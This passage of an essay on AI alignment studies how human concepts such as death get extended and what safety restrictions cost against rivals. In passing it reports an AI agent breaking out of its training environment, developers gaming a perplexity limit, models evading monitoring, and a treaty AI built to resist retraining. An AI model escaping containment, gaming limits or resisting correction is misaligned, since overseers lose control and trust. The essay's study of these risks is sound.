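A million ordinary deaths from 1900 would fit all three rules equally well. The philosopher Robert Veatch favoured the rule about consciousness because he thought consciousness was the most important part of being human. His critics feared treating a living person as a corpse, and doubted that doctors could be sure consciousness had gone. The dispute was partly about evidence, but better evidence would not have settled whether a body that breathes without a mind is a dead person.

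Miles's argument is strongest against a training set that contains only facts about diamonds and bodies. A larger set could include facts about people, such as what legislators decided about ventilators and the reasons they gave. These facts are also objective, and they reveal a good deal about values. An AI trained on them might predict fairly well how people would extend the next concept.

A good prediction wouldn't always be enough, though. An accurate prediction about brain death would have been that people would disagree for decades. And where extending a concept means making a decision, as with the dying man's scan, people may want to decide for themselves even if an AI could have guessed the result. Miles's argument is therefore less of a problem for the delegation chain, where people supply the values at every link, than for a program that tries to skip the links.

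### Deciding that a stage is complete

Before an AI may treat a once unclear question as having a clear answer, somebody has to judge that people have settled it. An obvious test is whether agreement lasts. Separate groups could read full descriptions of the new cases, hear the best arguments on each side, give their answers, and answer again a year later. The stage would be complete if nearly everyone agreed on the same answer both times.

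The sample has to consist of the new cases. In a random sample of American deaths, agreement could have exceeded 99.5 percent even if everybody disagreed about brain death. A year may also be far too short, given that the Uniform Law Commission reopened its definition after four decades. And lasting agreement proves little if somebody has manipulated the people who agree.

People could also check that the extended concept gives the same answers as before in old, clear cases. This would catch some kinds of drift, and it would count against Veatch's rule, because people in 1900 already knew of patients who breathed unaided but never woke, and counted them as alive. But it wouldn't help people choose between the heartbeat rule and the whole-brain rule, which differ only on patients kept going by a ventilator. It could also block a real improvement, since people who had always blamed miasma for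 flu outbreaks needed to change some of their old answers.

The chess study suggests teaching the concept to new people with a few examples, then testing them on cases they haven't seen. If they answer alike, they have probably learned the same rule. But people who learned Veatch's rule would do as well as people who learned the whole-brain rule, so we can't use the test to choose between the two rules.

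Asking for reasons as well as answers would help. Two people may agree that a patient is dead, one because his mind has gone and the other because his body can no longer function as a whole. Their agreement is likely to last only until a new machine can keep the body working without the mind. If the commission had asked for reasons in 1981, it would have found the disagreement that resurfaced later. But it might not have found wording that everyone could accept, and states would then have kept their conflicting laws. Requiring people to agree on their reasons could prevent a stage from ever closing.

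A bad extension can pass each of these tests, so the AI could apply a newly settled concept first to changes that people can undo. If people decided that patients in frozen sleep count as alive and later changed their minds, doctors could wake the patients. Legislators can also revise a definition of death, but surgeons can't return a heart they have already taken from a donor under the old definition.

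## What the restriction costs in capability and competition

Legislators could spend decades defining death partly because nobody gained much by settling it faster. An AI that waits for people to extend their concepts may compete with AIs that don't. The competitive disadvantage of a safety restriction is the performance or influence an AI loses compared with an AI built without it. If this disadvantage is large, the people who accept the restriction may end up with little say over the future, and the restriction will protect only the part of the world they still control.

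How much the restriction reduces capability and competitiveness depends on what it restricts. People could make the AI think in human concepts, so that they could read its forecasts directly, or they could leave its thinking alone and forbid it to bring about exotic transformations without permission. An AI that designs an aircraft using ideas nobody has a word for would break the first rule but not the second, because everyone can tell whether the aircraft flies.

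### Making the AI think in human concepts

When ARC announced its prizes in 2022, one reader suggested preventing the ontology mismatch by rewarding the predictor during training for being easy to study. Researchers would examine its network, and it would score higher if they found things they recognised. For example, a network with neurons for diamonds, robbers and sensors would score higher than one whose neurons matched nothing familiar.

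A researcher who co-wrote ARC's report replied that this would be uncompetitive. Training can outpace human science, so the best predictor might be one nobody can understand. A readable predictor would then make worse forecasts, and its owners would lose to competitors who didn't insist on readability. The researcher thought the idea might still work in practice if the readable predictor were only slightly worse and developers agreed not to build the more dangerous kind of system. But ARC wanted a method that didn't depend on such an agreement.

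The reader then asked why ARC's own methods were any better. Those methods also work against efficiency, because they try to push the reporter away from a fast simulation of human beliefs and towards a slower, honest translation.

ARC guessed that training the reporter would take 10 percent as much computing power as training the predictor. If the predictor takes 100 units, the total is 110. Doubling the reporter's computing power would bring the total to 120, an increase of about 9 percent. But if making the predictor readable doubled the computing power it needed to reach the same accuracy, the total would be 210, an increase of about 91 percent. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how much computing power readability would require. The comparison also assumes that translation continues to take little computing power. If the reporter's dictionary grew along with the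 predictor, as ARC feared it might, the reporter could come to need most of the computing power.

Christiano doubted that the reward would work at all. If researchers rewarded a model for having interesting neurons, training might produce neurons that looked interesting but did nothing. To prevent this, they would need to define what it means for a neuron to play a real part in the computation, and he knew of no good definition. In the hardest case, the most efficient way of thinking is completely alien. The proposal would then need an argument that every alien model has a comprehensible counterpart of similar size that behaves the same way.

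Spending more might not help either. Another reader asked whether ARC knew of a method that worked but was far too expensive. Christiano suggested training an AI to predict what people would predict, and using debate and assisted science to improve those predictions. But for abilities far beyond human ones, he knew of no method that would work even at great expense, and he thought finding one would solve most of the problem. Forcing an AI to use human concepts may therefore limit what it can do, however much its owners spend.

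Christiano has also given the example of an AI that wants to build a particle accelerator and defends its design with an argument no physicist can follow. People could approve the design and see whether it works. If they always refuse such designs, they permanently give up many things the AI could do. A rule against exotic transformations would let them build the accelerator, because the question of whether it accelerates particles has a clear answer.

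### What the AI could still do

| Capability | Effect of the rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem or designing a bridge | None | The result is clearly a proof or a bridge, however strange the method |
| Developing a malaria vaccine | None | It stays clear who is alive and who they are |
| Fitting an implant that might change memory | Delay | Somebody has to find out whether it would stay clear who the patient is |
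| Freezing a healthy person for a century | Delay | People have to decide whether to call her alive |
| Copying a mind or merging two people's memories | Forbidden, unless people permit it or extend their concepts | Nobody can yet say how many people there are afterwards, or who they are |

Most of what makes a company or a country powerful belongs in the first two rows, because chips, power stations, software, drugs and weapons rarely make it unclear who is alive. Even a rival without this restriction might gain little from copying human minds. The copies would be valuable if skilled workers were scarce, but an AI that could make them could probably already do most of the work itself. The restriction would harm the dying man who wants a brain scan far more than it would harm the AI's owner.

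The main exception is that AI systems copy themselves. If "how many people are there?" is on the list, and the AI might be a person, then starting a second copy of it could make the answer unclear. A company that ran a million copies would have to shut most of them down or wait for a better science of consciousness, while its rivals carried on. Designers could avoid this by asking only how many humans there are. The rule would then barely hold companies back, but it would leave out the beings that Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy is meant to protect.

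No checker can find the exact edge of the determinate range, so some acceptable plans will also be rejected. These false alarms do little harm if the AI has many good plans and the alarms are independent. If a factory could use any of ten almost equally good designs, and a checker wrongly rejected each with a probability of 20 percent, it would reject all ten only about once in 10 million cases. But a checker that treats every new mechanism as suspicious might reject all ten together. A rival would then have its greatest advantage in the projects where new ideas matter most.

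### Copying a rival's strategy

Under the delegation chain, an AI only has to keep people safe and gather resources for them to use later. Christiano and colleagues write that it needs to plan far ahead only if it is competing with an unaligned AI that does. If no AI can gain influence over the far future, the aligned AI loses nothing by focusing on the near term.

Christiano had made the general case for this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-term future, a group of people with comparable resources could do something similar and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for. If the unaligned AI gets rich by building factories, an aligned one can build the same factories and give the money to its owners.

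The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

The argument relies on a similar symmetry when applied to AI. If an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest, the people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can copy what the AI does, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, leaving people with about 99 percent. Christiano says there is no clean argument for assuming that people can copy the AI in this way. He treats the assumption as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail.

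He considers alignment the most important. If people can build capable AI systems but not aligned ones, they can't use AI to gather influence for themselves. Several of the other failures arise because people need things that an AI doesn't.

People are physically fragile. They need food, clean air and protection from disease, so an AI that cares only about paperclips could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague. Christiano mentions the extreme defence of putting people in storage and reviving them later, though he doesn't expect this to be necessary. An AI that has to keep clear answers to human questions would have trouble using that defence, because it may be unclear whether people in storage are alive. The restriction could therefore rule out a last resort that people might need in an emergency.

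If an AI does whatever its owner wants, an enemy can also redirect it by persuading the owner to want something else. She could protect herself by talking to others only under strict controls, but most people would hate to live like that. The restriction helps little here, since someone persuaded to love paperclips is still clearly alive and clearly the same person.

People also want to spend resources on their present lives, which complicates the argument. If an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources invests everything in the future, and people with the other 99 percent invest only a tenth of theirs, the AI makes about 9 percent of all the investment. Christiano responds by considering only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. An AI that cares more about the future than people do may then gain a one-time advantage, but the argument still applies to the influence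 that remains.

Wei Dai thought this answer was too glib. He argued that people might, on reflection, wish they had given the long term much more weight, and that even a one-time loss could deprive them of a large part of what the future might have offered. More fundamentally, he thought an AI that respects its owner's mistakes will do worse than one that corrects them, particularly if unaligned systems are looking for mistakes to exploit. Christiano replied that he was imagining an owner who asks her AI to make her money and make sure she stays in control of it, not one who tells it to start a car company. The AI would then use all the knowledge available to its rivals about which resources are worth having.

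This reply works well for questions about money but less well for borderline questions, because the AI is supposed to leave those to people even when they answer badly. If people kept refusing a brain implant that would let them negotiate better with a rival, a deferential AI would accept the refusal and the resulting disadvantage.

### When one side fears disaster more

A later critic built a small game in which copying the rival's strategy fails even though both players are perfectly rational. Players A and B each value their own victory at 3 and a disaster that destroys both at 0, but A values losing to B at 2, while B values losing to A at 0.

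Player A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Whoever presses the button has a 60 percent chance of winning; otherwise both players lose. If A passes, B has the same three choices, and if B also passes, each has an even chance of winning.

When B's turn comes, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, while passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. B would therefore press. A can predict this and compares three options:

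- pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8;
- passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because B will press;
- surrendering is worth 2.

A could press the button, as B would, but surrenders because A cares too much about avoiding disaster to want to press it. The symmetry argument depends on one side's gain always being the other's loss, but here both sides can lose at once.

People who care about keeping the world habitable resemble A more than B. Whether they have to give in depends on the numbers in the game. If A valued B's victory at 1 instead of 2, A would press the button rather than surrender, with a 40 percent chance of disaster. This suggests that people in A's position should look for an agreement before anyone reaches the button.

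The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised a related worry about a future in which alignment works and human labour no longer matters. Agents that pursue growth and power for their own sake, like locusts, might outcompete people who want to use resources for beauty, happiness or preventing suffering. One reader replied that much depends on whether attack or defence is easier. A slower group can keep what it has if defence is easier, but might lose everything if attack is. The reader guessed that there was an 80 percent chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and put the expected loss from ignoring the locusts at about 20 percent of the future's value.

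### A small difference in growth

Even a modest cost becomes important if it lowers growth every year. Let two actors start with equal resources, one growing at 20 percent a year under the restriction and the other at 25 percent without it. After *t* years, the slower actor's share of the total is

1.20^*t* / (1.20^*t* + 1.25^*t*).

| Years | Slower actor's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 40% |
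| 20 | 31% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 2% |

After 20 years the slower actor has about 38 times its original resources, and the faster one has about 87 times. If the two live in peace, the slower actor can be very comfortable with its 31 percent of the total. If they are rivals in a war or an auction, the share matters more than the amount.

A large head start only delays the result. If the restricted side began with 99 percent of all resources, the other side would still catch up after about 113 years.

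A single delay is much less harmful than slower growth. If both actors grow at 25 percent but the careful one starts a year late, its share is about 44 percent and stays there. A rule that delayed some brain implants by a year might have an effect like this, while one that slowed every cycle of research would be more like growing at 20 percent instead of 25.

The length of the restriction matters for the same reason. If people extended the relevant concepts after 20 years and the careful actor then grew as fast as its rival, it would keep its 31 percent. If they took 58 years, as long as the dispute about brain death has lasted so far, the careful actor would be left with about 9 percent.

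These figures assume that the actors don't trade, steal each other's ideas or fight. The restriction may reduce growth by much less than 5 percentage points, since exotic transformations contribute little to the economy. If the careful actor grew at 24.9 percent instead of 20, it would still hold more than 49 percent after 20 years.

### Agreements that bind both sides

If both actors accepted the restriction and grew at 20 percent, each would keep half. Either could then gain by secretly ignoring it, and after 20 years the one that cheated would have about 69 percent. But if the other side discovered this after two years and also dropped the restriction, the one that cheated first would have only about 52 percent, so quick detection would remove most of the incentive to cheat.

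In AI 2027, a forecast of how AI might develop, American and Chinese superintelligences jointly design a third system, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty between them. Enforcing the treaty takes priority over any later orders or attempts to retrain the system. That would make cheating difficult, but it would work badly for a rule about determinacy unless the treaty let people revise that rule. Otherwise the system might still forbid brain scans long after everyone had agreed on what "survive" means.

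Any such treaty needs a definition that companies or governments can't easily evade. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets out criteria for a definition that could be used to slow AI progress by limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Limiting the activities the definition covers should slow progress even if companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters, and they regard activities that use little computing power as negligible.

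A treaty on exotic transformations could also err on the side of caution, but it couldn't ignore small activities, because copying one mind in a sealed laboratory might use very little of a company's computing power. Experts would also find it harder to agree, because the treaty concerns cases that are hard to classify. To address this, the rule could apply whenever experts seriously disagree, but a rival could then obstruct a project by paying experts to disagree.

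### The 2026 proposals to limit capability

Recent proposals by two leading AI companies provide some evidence about whether rivals can coordinate, but they concern how capable an AI may become, not whether human questions keep clear answers. These are separate issues, because even a weak AI could make identity unclear by helping somebody copy a mind, while a superhuman one could spend a century proving theorems without doing so.

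On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Ontology mismatch raises a similar worry, but limiting ability would address it only indirectly.

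OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 1 in 10 chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower number means better predictions. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, the quantity that developers reduce in the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published the company's own figures. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports, Pachocki accepted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

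*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also unilaterally stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, because an agent had broken out of its training environment. The company said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal for limits doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, concluded that the proposal amounts to having no limits.

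Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first he gave is that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward.

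Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives another example from Kaplan's reply. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

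Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

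*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A model could assign zero probability to every token containing the letter Z and still be extremely capable. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into tokens.

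Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Companies could keep discovering better training methods. If someone stole those methods, or a company broke the agreement, capability could jump almost to the level it would have reached without the limit. They still support the proposal because it would give people more time and they could improve the standard later, but they think other ways of slowing AI would work better.

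A ban on exotic transformations could create an overhang too. An AI might learn how to copy minds before people permit it. Once people agreed that a copy counts as a survivor, millions of patients might ask for one, and mistakes in the new concept could affect all of them at once. People could prevent this by permitting only a few cases at first, as they might with any new treatment.

Two rivals published sensitive data within weeks of each other and each asked for shared standards, which is an encouraging sign that companies are willing to coordinate, at least in public. There is much less reason to expect an agreement to work well, since neither company had yet accepted a binding limit in these exchanges and they disagreed about what to measure. They had a number to argue about, whereas nobody has a comparable number for how clear human questions are. The restriction on exotic transformations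 does have the advantage that companies would give up much less of what they are competing for.

### The cost of waiting

An agreement that everyone kept would remove the competitive disadvantage, but people would still have to wait for whatever it forbade. Some philosophers think humanity should wait anyway. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period, perhaps centuries long, in which people are safe from catastrophe and work out what they value before doing anything irreversible to the long-term future. The delegation chain resembles this, except that each person thinks only about whom to trust next.

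In 2003 Nick Bostrom made an argument about delay that supports both sides. If humanity could settle other galaxies, every year of delay would waste the energy of countless stars and prevent an enormous number of lives. But those resources will last for billions of years. If they lasted exactly 1 billion, a delay of 10 million years would lose about 1 percent of them, which would be worth accepting if it cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. A delay of a century would lose only 1 part in 10 million. Someone who wants the most good lives overall should therefore wait if waiting makes the future even slightly safer.

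Bostrom noted that the answer changes for someone who cares mainly about people who are already alive, since they may die before the benefits arrive. About 60 million people die each year, so roughly 3 billion would die during a delay of fifty years. A fifty-year ban on brain scans would be one of the worst decisions anyone had ever made if scans let people survive, but those people would lose very little if scans only produce convincing imitations. Nobody can know how much harm the ban would do until people settle what counts as survival.

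The economist Robin Hanson attacked the long reflection in 2021. He argued that irreversible change is routine. Millions of people make small choices that tend in the same direction, and within a few decades the results are too widespread to undo without enormous expense. Stopping this would take a world government with far more control over everyday life than any government has now, which Hanson thought would be a terrible idea.

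His criticism is strong against a plan to stop all irreversible change, but weaker against a rule about exotic transformations. Under that rule, people could still build cities on the Moon, abandon their religions or stop having children, because none of these changes would make it unclear who was alive. Even so, the rule would need an authority that could stop an AI anywhere from copying minds, and each question added to the list would give that authority more to control.

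Hanson's critique leads to the charge of status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. In 2006 Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to detect this bias. Under the test, people who oppose both increasing and reducing something should explain why the present amount happens to be about right.

Ventilators saved many lives but also made it harder to say when some patients had died, and few people would give them up to have fewer unclear cases. Someone who opposes creating more unclear cases should therefore explain why the current number is acceptable. One reasonable explanation is that people who wait can still decide to copy minds next year, but people who have copied a million minds can't return to a world where nobody had to decide what to do with the copies. This justifies waiting while people think, but not a permanent ban. It also does little to help the dying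 man, for whom waiting is irreversible too.

The charge also loses some force because the restriction doesn't treat present human concepts as the best ones. A society that had copied minds for centuries might have clear rules about which copy inherits the house and which stays married. Under the restriction, an AI there would let people go on making copies. But it might have to ask them before leaving a newborn with only one body and no backup. That seems ordinary to us, but they might never have had to apply their word for "alive" to anyone so easy to lose.
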